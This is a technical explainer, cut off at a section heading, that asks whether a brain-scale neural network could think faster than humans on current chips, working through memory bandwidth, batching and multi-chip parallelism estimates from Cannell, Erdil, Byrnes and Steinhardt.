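# Could a brain-scale artificial mind run much faster than real time on current hardware?

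## How memory and chip design set the speed of a neural network

An artificial neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Each connection between one layer and the next has a strength, stored as a number called a weight or parameter. The weights hold what the network has learned, much as synapses do in a brain. The human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, and a network with about as many weights is "brain-scale". AI forecasters disagree about whether such a network could think much faster than a person on current chips.

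The dispute is about serial speed, which is how fast one mind takes steps that each depend on the step before. This differs from throughput, which is the total work per second of all copies together. A data centre can serve a million people at once and still give each of them an answer no faster than a person could think of it. Real time is the speed at which a human brain does the same thing, so a speed-up of 10 means ten times as fast as a brain.

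Some researchers expect current hardware to run many copies of a large mind at about human speed. Others expect that engineers could run one mind tens or hundreds of times faster than that by spreading it over enough chips. Both groups rely on the same facts about how a chip fetches and multiplies numbers. Those facts also rule out a much simpler argument that people still make.

### Clock ticks and nerve impulses

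A processor's transistors switch in time with a clock signal that ticks about a billion times a second (1 GHz). Neurons typically fire between 1 and 100 times a second. The clock is therefore ten million to a billion times faster, but this ratio does not measure how much faster an artificial mind could think.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom puts processing speed first in a list of machine advantages, which is extracted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Neurons peak at about 200 Hz, he wrote, "a full seven orders of magnitude slower than a modern microprocessor" at 2 GHz. From this gap he drew the limited conclusion that a brain has to do most things in parallel, because it has time for little more than a hundred sequential operations in a second, and that a machine would not have this constraint.

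Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, reached a similar figure from physics in *True Sources of Disagreement* (2008). He argued that a synapse gives off about a million times the thermodynamic minimum heat for a one-bit operation, so it should be possible to "run a brain at a million times the speed" without any exotic form of computing. This argument concerns physical limits and doesn't establish what existing chips can do. An early reader of the post objected to any comparison of firing rates with clock speeds, because processors at the time had only a couple of megabytes of fast memory and had to go off the chip for everything else, while neurons store their memory locally.

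Yudkowsky and Nate Soares revived the argument in 2025, with a safety margin, in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the book's companion site, repeats the argument that transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire a hundred times. Even if one neural spike took a thousand transistor operations, it concludes, an AI on current hardware could think 10,000 times faster than a human. (A billion, divided by a thousand and then by a hundred, is 10,000.) The site adds that the comparison doesn't predict how many operations a neuron's work would really take, but without such a prediction the 10,000 figure is unsupported.

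### From one tick to one word

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (2024), the AI researcher Ege Erdil tried to supply the missing number. His example is Nvidia's A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for AI work with a 1.41 GHz clock.

One tick of that clock lasts less than a nanosecond, which is too short to do anything useful. Reading a number from the nearest cache, a small store beside the arithmetic units, takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next cache takes 200 to 350. Matrix multiplication is the most basic operation of a neural network. Including the overhead of launching each piece of work, even the smallest one takes the A100 about 4.5 microseconds, or some 6,300 ticks. The book's allowance of a thousand ticks therefore runs out before the network finishes one layer.

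A multiplication that short also wastes most of the chip's arithmetic capacity. An A100 gets near the arithmetic rate on its data sheet only when a single multiplication is large enough to last about 100 microseconds. A typical language model has about 100 layers, and each layer needs at least two multiplications that must run one after the other. At 100 microseconds each, 200 multiplications take 20 milliseconds.

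Those 20 milliseconds are the time for one forward pass, in which an input runs through all the layers. A language model ordinarily needs one forward pass to produce each token, a unit of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. It can't begin the next token until it has produced the previous one. Erdil therefore estimated a speed of about 50 sequential tokens a second, and offered this as the reason nobody had seen large models served much faster.

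This estimate dates from 2024, and some systems now run much faster. The 4.5 microseconds is the minimum time for a multiplication on that chip, while the 100 microseconds is the time each one takes when the operator keeps the chip busy. At the minimum, two hundred multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, which is about 1,100 tokens a second. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is therefore the speed of an efficiently used GPU, and an owner who cared only about speed could far exceed it if the multiplications were small enough. Even 0.9 milliseconds is well over a million clock ticks, so at either speed the clock rate is no guide to the speed of thought.

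Erdil went further and denied that current models think faster than humans in any meaningful sense, but that part of the post is weaker. It rests on an estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second, roughly as many as an H100, the A100's successor, and that this would be enough to run a large language model of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. That estimate compares total arithmetic, and the brain doesn't produce 1,000 tokens a second even if it has enough computing power to do so in principle. Erdil says he prefers to measure throughput, which is reasonable for many purposes but doesn't show how quickly one mind gets through a chain of thoughts.

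A commenter under the post, an engineer who works on chips for running AI models, accepted the account of GPUs but objected that a GPU is only one way to build the machine. Another way is to give every connection its own multiplier. By the engineer's count an H100 has about 564,000 multipliers, so a model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as much silicon, and it would run roughly a million times faster than a brain. Another participant replied that 10^15 multipliers on one piece of silicon would cover about two square kilometres, and that the speed of light would then limit the clock to about 300 kHz. The engineer proposed using thousands of separate chips with optical links instead, with each group working on its own layer, but added that nobody would build this because the same silicon earns far more when many users share it. The machine doesn't exist, so the exchange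 settles little about current hardware, but it does show that GPUs are held back by having to move a very large number of weights to relatively few multipliers.

### Why the weights have to travel

The weights of a layer with D inputs and F outputs form a matrix of F rows and D columns. The chip computes each output by multiplying every input by the matching weight in one row and adding up the products. Computing all the outputs this way is called matrix-vector multiplication, and it uses each weight exactly once, for one multiplication and one addition.

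The weights of a large model don't fit in the small, fast memory on the chip itself (SRAM). They are stored in HBM, a larger, slower memory next to the chip, and must be moved onto the chip before it can use them. The H100 has 80 GB of HBM. It can move 3.35 terabytes a second from HBM to its arithmetic units (its memory bandwidth) and perform at most 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers. Both rates come from *How fast can an LLM go?*, a worked estimate of the limits on language-model speed.

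A layer of 10,000 by 10,000 weights, at one byte each, takes up 100 million bytes. Moving those bytes takes that chip 30 microseconds, while the layer's 200 million operations take only a tenth of a microsecond, so the arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time.

Engineers call this the von Neumann bottleneck, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1945 described a computer with separate units for memory and arithmetic. One reader of Erdil's work traced the bottleneck to geometry. On a flat chip, the capacity for arithmetic grows with the chip's area, but the connections that supply the data grow only with the length of its edge. In a three-dimensional machine, arithmetic grows with volume and connections only with surface area. A brain mostly avoids the problem because a synapse both stores its strength and applies it, so the value doesn't have to be fetched from elsewhere.

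There is a way to spend the idle time. If several inputs are waiting for the same layer, the chip can set them side by side as the columns of a second matrix and multiply the two matrices together. Each weight now crosses from memory once and serves every column. Engineers call the set of inputs a batch. With B inputs in the batch and one byte per number,

operations = 2 × B × D × F

bytes moved = B × D + D × F + B × F

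When B is much smaller than D and F, the middle term (the weights) makes up nearly all of the traffic, and the chip does about 2B operations per byte moved. An H100 can do 591 operations in the time it takes to move a byte. Setting 2B equal to 591 gives B = 295, the threshold in *How fast can an LLM go?*. An extra input adds almost no time to a forward pass below about 295 tokens per batch, where memory is the bottleneck, but it slows the whole batch above that threshold, where arithmetic is the bottleneck.

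Reading a prompt easily clears this threshold, because all its tokens are available from the start and the chip can process them together. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before it, so B stays at 1, below the threshold, for a single user or a single mind.

### Twenty GPUs and one user

*Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* (Erdil, 2023) works out what this means for a model with 1.6 trillion parameters at 8 bits each. The parameters take up 1.6 terabytes, so it takes 20 H100s just to hold them. Each GPU holds 5% of every layer so that all 20 can work on the same layer at once, an arrangement called tensor parallelism.

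A forward pass needs one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 3.2 trillion operations. Erdil assumed each H100 performs 3 × 10^15 operations a second, so 20 of them finish the arithmetic in about 0.05 milliseconds. Together, the 20 GPUs read 60 terabytes a second from memory, so reading the 1.6 terabytes of weights takes 27 milliseconds. Utilisation, the share of the peak arithmetic rate that does useful work, is 0.05 divided by 27, or about 0.2%. Traffic between the GPUs, which Erdil left out of the calculation, would lower utilisation further.

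His arithmetic rate is too high. Nvidia's data sheets tend to quote a rate that assumes half the weights are zero. Without that assumption, the H100's rate is the 1,979 trillion operations a second given above. At that rate, and with a memory speed of 3.35 terabytes a second, the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds and reading from memory takes 24 milliseconds. Utilisation rises to 0.3%, which doesn't change the argument.

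How the model is divided among the chips matters much more. Splitting each of the model's 20 layers across all 20 GPUs lets one mind use their combined memory bandwidth. If Erdil had instead put each layer on its own GPU, the GPUs would have had to work in turn, each reading its 80 GB while the other 19 stood idle, and a single pass would have taken about half a second.

With 100 users in the batch, the GPUs do a hundred times the arithmetic for each reading of the weights, and utilisation rises to about 20%. Full use would take about 295 simultaneous users, the figure given above. Erdil estimated around 1,000, because an H100 can do roughly a thousand operations for each byte it reads. But each one-byte weight needs two operations, which halves the number, and more careful hardware figures reduce it to 295. On either estimate, someone who wanted sole use of the machine at a reasonable speed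 would pay hundreds of times what a customer in a full batch pays.

Batching is also limited by the key-value cache, where the model keeps a record of each user's conversation so far. The chip must read these records as well as the weights at each step, and it has to read each user's record separately because they are all different. *How fast can an LLM go?* calculates the speed of a Llama 3 model from Meta with 69.3 billion parameters, running on two H100 GPUs. With 64 users and about 1,500 tokens of text each, the records add 16 GB to the 69 GB of weights. Reading both takes 12.75 milliseconds, so each user gets 78 tokens a second and the two GPUs together produce about 5,000.

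With one user instead of 64, the machine generates 96 tokens a second. Going from one user to 64 reduces each user's speed by less than a fifth and multiplies total throughput by more than fifty, which is why almost every commercial operator runs large batches. Dedicating the machine to a single mind would therefore make that mind only slightly faster. These figures are upper limits, and on public benchmarks most real configurations reached between 20% and 50% of the calculated performance.

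### The time to read a full memory

In Erdil's example, the weights exactly fill the memory of the chips that hold them, so each chip has to read its entire memory once per token. The time this takes doesn't depend on the number of chips, so 20 full H100s take as long as one. It equals a chip's memory capacity divided by its memory bandwidth. An H100 has 80 GB of memory and reads 3.35 terabytes a second, so a full read takes 24 milliseconds. A model that fills its chips and uses all its weights for every token therefore can't generate more than 42 tokens a second on H100s, whatever their clock rate.

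Nvidia's published specifications give the same ratio for ten years of its data-centre chips.

| Chip | Year | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Memory read time (ms) | Readings per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 | 0.72 | 22 | 45 |
| V100 | 2018 | 32 | 0.90 | 36 | 28 |
| A100 | 2020 | 80 | 2.04 | 39 | 25 |
| H100 | 2022 | 80 | 3.35 | 24 | 42 |
| H200 | 2024 | 141 | 4.8 | 29 | 34 |
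| B200 | 2024 | 180 | 8 | 23 | 44 |
| B300 | 2025 | 288 | 8 | 36 | 28 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 288 | 22 | 13 | 76 |

The read time showed no trend from 2016 to 2025, varying between 22 and 39 milliseconds while bandwidth grew elevenfold and capacity eighteenfold. Part of the reason is that makers enlarge HBM largely by adding stacks, and each stack adds wires as well as storage, so bandwidth rises along with capacity. Rubin is the first chip in the series to leave that range. Nvidia announced it with nearly three times the bandwidth of the B300 and no more memory, which reduces the read time to 13 milliseconds. That is about half the H100's read time, but arithmetic rates rose much faster over the same period. This growing imbalance increases the batch that a chip needs for full use, which by the same formula rose from about 153 tokens on the A100 with 16-bit numbers to 295 on the H100 with 8-bit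 numbers.

Several methods can bring the time per token below the 24 milliseconds that an H100 takes to read its full memory. Spreading the 1.6 terabytes over 40 H100s instead of 20 halves the amount each chip has to read, which cuts the reading time to 12 milliseconds. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the traffic again. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, so chips serving a single user can leave the rest unread. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in a single forward pass. When the predictions are right, one reading of the weights yields several tokens. The case for very fast minds relies on spreading the weights over more chips, which works only until the chips spend more time exchanging results than reading memory.

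### What counts as human speed

To call 42 tokens a second fast or slow, one needs a figure for the brain. Two are in common use.

One yardstick for real time is the speed of verbal thought. The psychologist Rodney Korba put the rate of silent inner speech at about 380 words a minute, or about 8 tokens a second. Skilled readers take in 250 to 350 words a minute, so his figure seems at least roughly right. By this yardstick, a model that fills the memory of its H100s runs at about five times real time, and Erdil's 50 tokens a second is about six times real time. That is more than 2,000 words a minute, faster than anyone reads, although Erdil described it as not too far from human reading speed.

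However, inner speech uses fragments that stand for whole sentences. When Korba counted the full sentences, the rate was about 4,200 words a minute, or 93 tokens a second. Compared with that rate, the same model runs at less than half of real time.

The other yardstick is the firing rate of neurons, which should be compared with memory read time. When a neuron fires, the signal goes out through its synapses, so a brain uses its stored connections between 1 and 100 times a second. An H100 with its memory full of weights uses them 42 times a second. If each read of the memory did the work of one round of firing at 100 Hz, an artificial brain on full H100s would run at 0.4 times real-time speed, with none of the seven-orders-of-magnitude advantage in the clock-speed argument.

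A forward pass, however, sends the signal through about a hundred layers in sequence, and Bostrom's limit for the brain was about a hundred sequential operations per second. If one layer is equivalent to one round of neural firing, each pass contains a second's worth of serial thought, and 42 passes per second is 42 times real time. The same chip, with its memory full, could therefore be anywhere from slightly slower than a brain to about forty times faster, depending on how much of a brain's work one pass is taken to represent. The advantage of the verbal comparison is that both sides can be measured, though it applies cleanly only to machines that think in words.

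## The case for many copies at about human speed

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes GPU software and runs a marketplace for rented GPUs, has argued since about 2010 that current kinds of chips will run brain-scale minds at about human speed, and that buying more chips gets the owner more minds. He makes this case most fully in *Brain Efficiency*, a January 2022 essay. Cannell accepts that processors tick about a million times faster than neurons fire, but he thinks a GPU loses that advantage moving weights back and forth.

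### A thousand GPUs and a thousand copies

The argument begins by comparing one GPU with one brain, which do roughly equal amounts of arithmetic. Cannell counts about one multiplication each time a signal crosses a synapse, which gives a whole-brain total that a single high-end GPU of 2021 could match. In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil also finds that an H100 roughly matches a brain, but he notes that it draws 700 watts and the brain 20.

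At one byte per synapse, a brain-scale network takes up 100 terabytes, and a GPU holds less than a thousandth of that. Storing the network therefore takes about 1,000 GPUs, even though one GPU could do its arithmetic at human speed. Together, those GPUs can do about 1,000 times as much arithmetic as the network needs at that speed.

Batching uses the surplus by having the GPUs fetch each weight once and apply it to 1,000 copies of the network. The copies share the weights, but each is thinking about something different. The cluster then runs 1,000 minds at human speed.

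The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes suggested using 300 GPUs to run one mind 300 times faster, which would seem more useful than running many copies at human speed. Cannell expected "1 brain at real-time speed at best". He replied that GPUs reach their full arithmetic rate only when they multiply matrices by matrices, with about a thousand inputs sharing each weight, and a single mind supplies only one input at a time. To run it 1,000 times faster, the GPUs would have to fetch every weight 1,000 times as often, and they have no bandwidth to spare.

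By the same reasoning, he said, a million GPUs would run a million minds at human speed rather than give a thousandfold speed-up. They would form 1,000 clusters, each running 1,000 copies of a different network.

Cannell also put a price in energy on all this fetching. A bit travels about 3 centimetres from a GPU's memory to its arithmetic units, and a wire uses about 10^-19 joules to carry one bit one nanometre. For a network of 10^15 bits, one reading costs

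10^15 bits × 3 × 10^7 nm × 10^-19 J = 3,000 joules

Reading the weights 100 times a second takes 300 kilowatts. A brain keeps its weights in place and sends only each neuron's output over long distances, and it has about 10,000 times fewer neurons than synapses. If 1,000 copies share the cluster, the power comes to 300 watts per copy, while a single mind running alone would use the full 300 kilowatts.

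### The formula of 2015

Cannell had put the trade between copies and speed into a formula in 2015:

B × flops = M × F × N

Here flops is the number of arithmetic operations the hardware can do per second, M is the number of copies, F is how many times per second each copy updates its synapses, and N is the number of synapses in the network. The right-hand side is therefore the total number of synaptic updates per second. B is the software's efficiency, which equals 1 when every operation the chip could do goes into an update.

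His example was a one-teraflop GPU (10^12 operations a second) running a network of a billion synapses. With 100 copies at 10 Hz, the right-hand side is 100 × 10 × 10^9 = 10^12, so B is 1. A single copy on the same GPU would run at only about 50 Hz, or 5 × 10^10 updates a second, so B would fall to 0.05.

At full efficiency, the GPU would run a single copy at 1,000 Hz, but the memory bottleneck cuts that by a factor of 20, to 50 Hz. In Cannell's example, then, an owner who runs one copy instead of a hundred gives up 95% of the total work but gets a mind that thinks five times as fast as each of the hundred did.

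The formula doesn't predict how B changes with the number of copies, and the whole dispute depends on that relationship. Cannell based his value of B on what software of the time achieved, about 1 with a hundred copies, and expected it to double roughly every year.

Scaling the example up, he estimated that a thousand such GPUs could in theory run 100 copies of a network with a trillion synapses at 10 Hz. He called this size and speed "borderline plausible" for a human-level mind, but thought 10 trillion synapses at 100 Hz more realistic, which would take 100,000 GPUs for the same 100 copies. His figure of 1,000 GPUs per brain was thus an average over a large batch, and 1,000 GPUs could not have run a single brain on their own. He also warned that the calculation assumed near-perfect scaling, whereas communication between chips limits how large a model can get. The largest supercomputers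 of the day also had fewer than 100,000 GPUs.

### A hundred terabytes on full H100s

The public specifications of the H100 chip make it possible to test the argument. The network's 100 terabytes exactly fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. Each chip takes 24 milliseconds to read its full memory, so the chips, working in parallel, can read the whole network 42 times a second. A network ten times as large would need 12,500 H100s, which would also read it 42 times a second.

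Around 2010, Cannell made a similar calculation for the GPUs of that time. They could move about 100 bytes per clock tick for every billion bytes of memory, so reading all of it took ten million ticks, or a hundredth of a second at 1 GHz. He concluded that a GPU simulation of the cortex "could run at maybe normal human speed". On those figures, a GPU could read its full memory 100 times a second, while an H100 can do so 42 times a second, so more than a decade of faster chips has not increased the speed of a mind that fills the memory.

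One forward pass of the network takes 2 × 10^14 operations, and the 1,250 GPUs can do about 2.5 × 10^18 operations a second. The table gives the result for different numbers of copies. It leaves out each copy's working memory and the time the GPUs spend exchanging results.

| Copies | Passes per second, each copy | Passes per second, all copies | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 42 | 0.3% |
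| 100 | 42 | 4,200 | 34% |
| 295 | 42 | 12,400 | 100% |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12,400 | 100% |

Up to 295 copies can run on the same hardware without slowing one another down. This is the best evidence for Cannell's view that owners will run many copies, because an owner who runs only one gains no speed by giving up the other 294.

Whether these copies run at human speed depends on how much brain time one pass simulates. Cannell models the brain as a recurrent network, in which the output of each step feeds back into the whole network at the next. He estimates that one step of the cortex takes about 10 milliseconds, or 100 steps a second. If every step requires reading all the weights, a single mind on full H100s runs at the 0.4 times real time given earlier. At that step rate, the cluster has enough arithmetic for about 124 brains, well short of 1,000. His 2015 example uses 10 steps a second. At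 that rate, 1,000 copies run slightly faster than real time, and a single copy runs at about four times real time.

A layered network takes more than one step per reading of its weights, and it would reach the earlier figure of 42 times real time if each layer did the work of one step in the cortex. Cannell's "real-time speed at best" therefore applies to a recurrent network that takes only one step per reading, not to every network with 100 trillion weights.

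He revised his inputs in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, published in April 2023. He now put the brain's capacity at perhaps 10 terabytes, and gave a high-end GPU 100 gigabytes of memory, 10^15 operations a second and only about 10^12 memory accesses a second. On these figures, one mind fits in the memory of 100 GPUs, where it had needed 1,000 before. He estimated that the brain performs 10^14 synaptic operations a second, but counted this as equivalent to perhaps 10^16 on a GPU, which multiplies every weight at every step whether or not the neuron behind it has fired. The 100 GPUs can do 10^17 operations a second, enough to run ten copies, or one for every ten GPUs instead of the earlier one per GPU.

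The new figures support his answer to Byrnes. A hundred GPUs make 10^14 memory accesses a second, which equals the brain's rate. One mind would run in real time if the GPUs could fetch only the weights in use at each moment, and much slower if they had to fetch all the weights.

### Three ways to share a reading

Cannell lists three places to find enough calculations that can share each weight a GPU fetches, and he thinks the great advances in deep learning are largely ways of exploiting them.

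A convolutional network shares weights across space by using the same small set of weights to look for an edge or a patch of colour at every position in a picture. In an image of a million pixels, each weight can do up to a million multiplications for one fetch from memory, even when a single mind is looking at a single picture. Using the same weights everywhere suits the early stages of vision, because an edge looks the same wherever it appears, but Cannell considers it far too restrictive for the higher regions of a brain. Biological brains can hardly use the method, because a synapse sits in one place and can't be applied elsewhere.

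The weights can also serve many copies at once, which is the batching described above. This doesn't restrict the design of the network, but each copy needs its own memory of what it has been doing. In the Llama example of the previous section, each user's record of about 1,500 tokens took up a quarter of a gigabyte, or about 0.4% of the size of the weights. If a brain-scale mind needed working memory in the same proportion, 1,000 copies would need about 360 terabytes on top of the 100 for the weights, and the owner would have to buy about 4,500 more H100s. The GPUs would also have to read all of this working memory at each step. Real minds might need much more or much less, and Cannell allows that compression could reduce the amount, but each additional copy would still need some memory.

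Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, share weights across time. During training, as when reading a prompt, GPUs can process thousands of tokens of a text in one pass, using each weight for all of them, without needing a thousand separate working memories. Cannell estimated in 2023 that GPT-4 had taken in more than 100 human lifetimes of experience in about three months of training, about 10,000 times faster than a person could live through it.

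Transformers give up recursion to process many positions in parallel. In a recurrent network, the final result of one step is an input to the next, so the steps have to run in order. A transformer can process all positions together because each layer uses only what the layer below has computed for earlier positions. This limits the number of sequential steps to the number of layers, unless the model writes a token and reads it back in. Writing tokens allows longer chains of steps, but the model has to produce each token before it can process the next, so a single mind is back to a batch of one. Cannell pointed out that the 10,000-fold acceleration applies to training, and added that this was a good thing.

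This weakens the third option as a way to fast thought, but makes it important for another reason. A model can absorb what people have already written very quickly and still be slow to work out anything new. Cannell thought this also limited how quickly such models could learn from their own experience.

### Hardware that doesn't move its weights

Cannell expects that only neuromorphic hardware, which keeps memory and computation together, will combine brain scale with high speed. The basic design is a grid of crossed wires. Input signals enter along the rows, and a small device at each crossing multiplies the signal by a stored weight. The products add up along the columns. The grid multiplies a whole matrix by a vector without fetching weights from separate memory, so it doesn't need to process inputs in large batches to be efficient.

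Cannell's first version of the idea, around 2010, relied on memristors, components whose electrical resistance depends on the current that has passed through them. He calculated that a brain-scale machine would need 10^14 of them and could think a million times faster than a person. At the price of flash memory, the memristors would cost about $200,000. The machine might use a megawatt. The connections between its regions would have to carry many petabits a second, and he hoped optical links could do this. Hewlett-Packard planned to sell memristor memory by 2013. In 2023 Cannell conceded that memristors had been overhyped and had failed, though research on them continued.

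*Brain Efficiency* also gives a lower estimate of the possible speed. Energy use rises in proportion to the synapses' operating rate, so a neuromorphic machine that matched the brain at 10 watts and 1 kHz would need 10 kilowatts at 1 MHz. In a device the size of a brain, that gives off about as much heat per unit of surface as a GPU. At 1 GHz it would need 10 megawatts and get hotter than the surface of the sun. Ordinary cooling would therefore allow a machine that compact a speed-up of about a thousand, compared with the million he had imagined in 2010.

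Cannell thinks the market will favour neuromorphic computers once they exist. He compares one that runs 1,000 different minds at 100 times human speed with a GPU cluster that runs 1,000 copies of one mind at human speed for the same price. Nobody would buy the cluster. But the thought experiment assumes the prices are equal, and it doesn't address what a determined owner could do with GPUs before neuromorphic computers exist.

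### Wasteful or impossible

Cannell claims that giving a large cluster to a single mind is wasteful and, separately, that the mind would not run much faster even if its owner accepted the waste. In the discussion that followed *Brain Efficiency*, he said that a 1,000-fold speed-up "just isn't possible in any near future time frame" for a brain-sized model on GPUs.

Running a single mind on the cluster is wasteful because, when the H100s' memory is full, it uses only 0.3% of their arithmetic capacity, whatever the size of the network. At 2022 prices, Cannell estimated that renting data-centre GPUs would cost about $20,000 a year for each of 1,000 copies. A mind with sole use of the cluster would therefore cost about $20 million a year, and most customers would prefer 1,000 copies for the same money.

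A much faster mind may still be possible, because the limit of 42 readings a second applies only when the chips' memory is full. If the owner spreads the same 100 terabytes over 12,500 H100s, each chip holds 8 gigabytes and reads them in 2.4 milliseconds, so the whole network can be read 420 times a second. Utilisation stays at 0.3%, because the owner has bought ten times the arithmetic capacity and the mind does ten times the work. At Cannell's prices, the tenfold speed-up would cost about $200 million a year, a great deal for one mind but within the means of a large company or a government.

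Cannell's remark about a million GPUs fails for the same reason, at least as far as memory is concerned. The GPUs could form 1,000 separate clusters, as he says, but they could also each take a tiny share of one network and read it in microseconds. Something else would have to prevent the speed-up, and the obvious candidate is the time the chips need to exchange results after every layer. Cannell had named communication as a limit in 2015, but in his reply to Byrnes he said the problem was really the von Neumann bottleneck, not the connections between chips. Spreading the weights more thinly relieves that bottleneck. He may still be right that a 1,000-fold speed-up is out of reach, but that would not rule out a speed-up of 10 or 100.

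Cannell added to the confusion by writing, in the conclusion of the essay's section on speed, that even a superintelligence would have little speed advantage over an artificial brain with the same kind of hardware and clock rate. His reason is that the brain recognises a scene in as little as a tenth of a second, which allows only a dozen or so steps of 10 milliseconds, so a cleverer design could hardly manage with fewer. The comparison is between two artificial minds on the same hardware, so it doesn't limit how much faster than a person either could think.

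By 2023 Cannell had largely given up the stronger claim. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* he lists speed as one of two basic differences between AI systems and people, and says that "by using enormous resources, they can operate much faster than us", provided that they work as a brain does, in few sequential steps with a great deal done in parallel. In a discussion the same year he wrote that AIs would become much smarter than humans mainly because they would run faster on much more power. He still held that GPU clusters can't run large recurrent networks at high speed. But if a recurrent network is spread over enough GPUs, each one can read its share of the weights quickly. The network's speed then depends on how long a thousand or ten thousand GPUs take to pass the result of one step to the next.

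## The case for one mind spread over many chips

The opposing case starts with Byrnes's suggestion of running one mind at 300 times human speed across 300 GPUs. He imagined that each GPU could do as much arithmetic as a brain but store only 1/300 of a brain.

Byrnes imagined each GPU holding a contiguous three-hundredth of the brain. Most connections in the brain are short, so most signals would stay inside one chip. He knew that delays between memory and arithmetic units, and between chips, would limit the speed-up, but he wasn't sure what the maximum was. He noted that a mind running at 300 times brain speed would still be very slow by some standards for silicon chips.

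Cannell's conclusion that a brain-scale mind would run in real time at best may hold for those 300 GPUs, because their memory is full. Spreading the same mind over more chips means it can be read from memory faster.

### Adding up memory bandwidth

When several chips share a model's weights, their combined bandwidth limits how fast the model can run for one user, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field. Each added chip therefore raises that limit.

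This rule gives the number of H100s needed to run a 100-terabyte network at Byrnes's 300-fold speed-up. If one pass through the weights does a second's worth of human thought, the chips have to read the whole network 300 times a second. Each H100 can then hold only 11 GB of the network, so it takes about 9,000 of them. If the network is recurrent and needs a pass for each of the brain's 100 steps a second, the chips have to read it 30,000 times a second. Each can then hold only 112 MB, so it takes about 900,000.

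Cannell himself has added up bandwidth this way. In a comment under Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he estimated that a network of 10^14 synapses needs 10^14 bytes a second. An RTX 4090, a gaming GPU, supplies 10^12, so he concluded that 100 of them could run the network. By the same reasoning, 1,000 GPUs would run it ten times faster.

His calculation leaves out storage. An RTX 4090 has 24 GB of memory, so holding 100 terabytes would take about 4,200 of them, which together would have 42 times the bandwidth he asked for. But a single mind would not get the full benefit of the extra bandwidth, because GPUs fetch data for idle synapses along with active ones.

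In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Nvidia researchers Davies, Crago and colleagues (2025) calculated how fast Meta's Llama 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, would run when spread over different numbers of chips similar to Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A single user would get 86 tokens a second with 8 chips, 290 with 32 and 776 with 128, so sixteen times as many chips make the model nine times as fast. The calculation assumes perfectly timed memory reads and no software overhead, so real systems will be slower.

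Measured gains can be much smaller. In *SiFAR*, Taneja, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ran a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on H200 GPUs. One GPU took 2.73 milliseconds per token and eight took 1.43, which is less than twice as fast. The eight GPUs spent 30% of that time exchanging results. Without the exchanges they would have taken about 1 millisecond, still far from an eightfold gain, because other overheads don't shrink as the work is divided. These overheads take up a large share of the time when the model is this small, because each GPU has little to read. A brain-scale network would give each chip more to do, at least until it was divided into equally small pieces.

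In *Distributed Inference with Minimal Off-Chip Traffic for Transformers on Low-Power MCUs* (2024), 64 small, low-power chips ran a scaled-up version of the TinyLlama model 60 times faster than one chip did. With 8 or 16 chips, the speed-up for a single block of the network was greater than the number of chips, because each chip's share of the block's weights was small enough to fit in its on-chip memory. The chip no longer had to fetch them from slower memory while it worked on the block.

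A brain-scale network could in principle get the same bonus. Davies and colleagues describe a hypothetical chip with 512 MB of on-chip memory and enough bandwidth, 117 terabytes a second, to read all of it in 4.4 microseconds. About 195,000 such chips would hold 100 terabytes and could read all of it about 230,000 times a second, so memory would hardly limit the mind's speed.

Communication between chips, rather than loading the weights, would limit the mind's speed. According to *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference* (2022), the time to load the weights falls in proportion to the number of chips, while communication time falls more slowly or not at all.

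### Cutting a matrix into tiles

Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, worked out in 2022 how fast a forward pass could be with plenty of GPUs. He wanted to know because AI systems may one day do research, and the speed of a pass would then affect how fast they do it.

His method cuts each weight matrix into square tiles and gives each GPU one tile. One A100 needs about 25 microseconds to multiply a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights by a batch of 256 inputs. With four A100s, the owner can cut the matrix into a two-by-two grid and each input into halves. Each GPU multiplies one half of every input by its tile, and the GPUs then add their partial results. Each tile has a quarter of the weights, so the multiplication takes about 6 microseconds.

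How far can the owner go before the GPUs run short of work? Let each tile be m weights wide and m high, and let the batch contain b inputs. At two bytes per number, each GPU has to do

operations = 2 × m² × b

bytes moved = 2 × m² + 4 × m × b

The first term of the second line is the tile's weights, and the other is the inputs and outputs. A GPU that does C operations a second and moves M bytes a second stays fully busy only if the arithmetic takes at least as long as the memory traffic. Steinhardt set m equal to b, and the smallest tile that meets the condition then has m = 3C/M. The time for one multiplication is

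2 × m³ / C = 54 × C² / M³

For an A100, with C at 312 trillion and M at 2 trillion, the tile is 468 weights wide and the multiplication takes 0.7 microseconds. The size of the whole matrix doesn't appear in the formula, since a larger matrix takes more GPUs but no more time. On this account, a brain-scale network could run as fast as a small one with the same number of layers.

The owner can go faster still by leaving the GPUs idle part of the time. If the owner divides both the tile width and the batch by k, each GPU's arithmetic falls by a factor of k³, but its memory traffic falls only by a factor of k². Memory traffic then limits the speed, so the multiplication takes 1/k² of the time and utilisation drops to 1/k.

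With the smaller tiles, each network also needs k² times as many GPUs. A fixed stock of GPUs can therefore hold only 1/k² as many networks, each serving 1/k as many copies. The owner gives up k³ copies for each one that runs k² times faster. With k = 5, one mind running 25 times faster replaces 125 copies, and the GPUs do a fifth as much work in total. This is a much better trade-off than in Cannell's 2015 example, where a fivefold gain in speed reduced the total work by 95%.

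### The 0.7-millisecond pass

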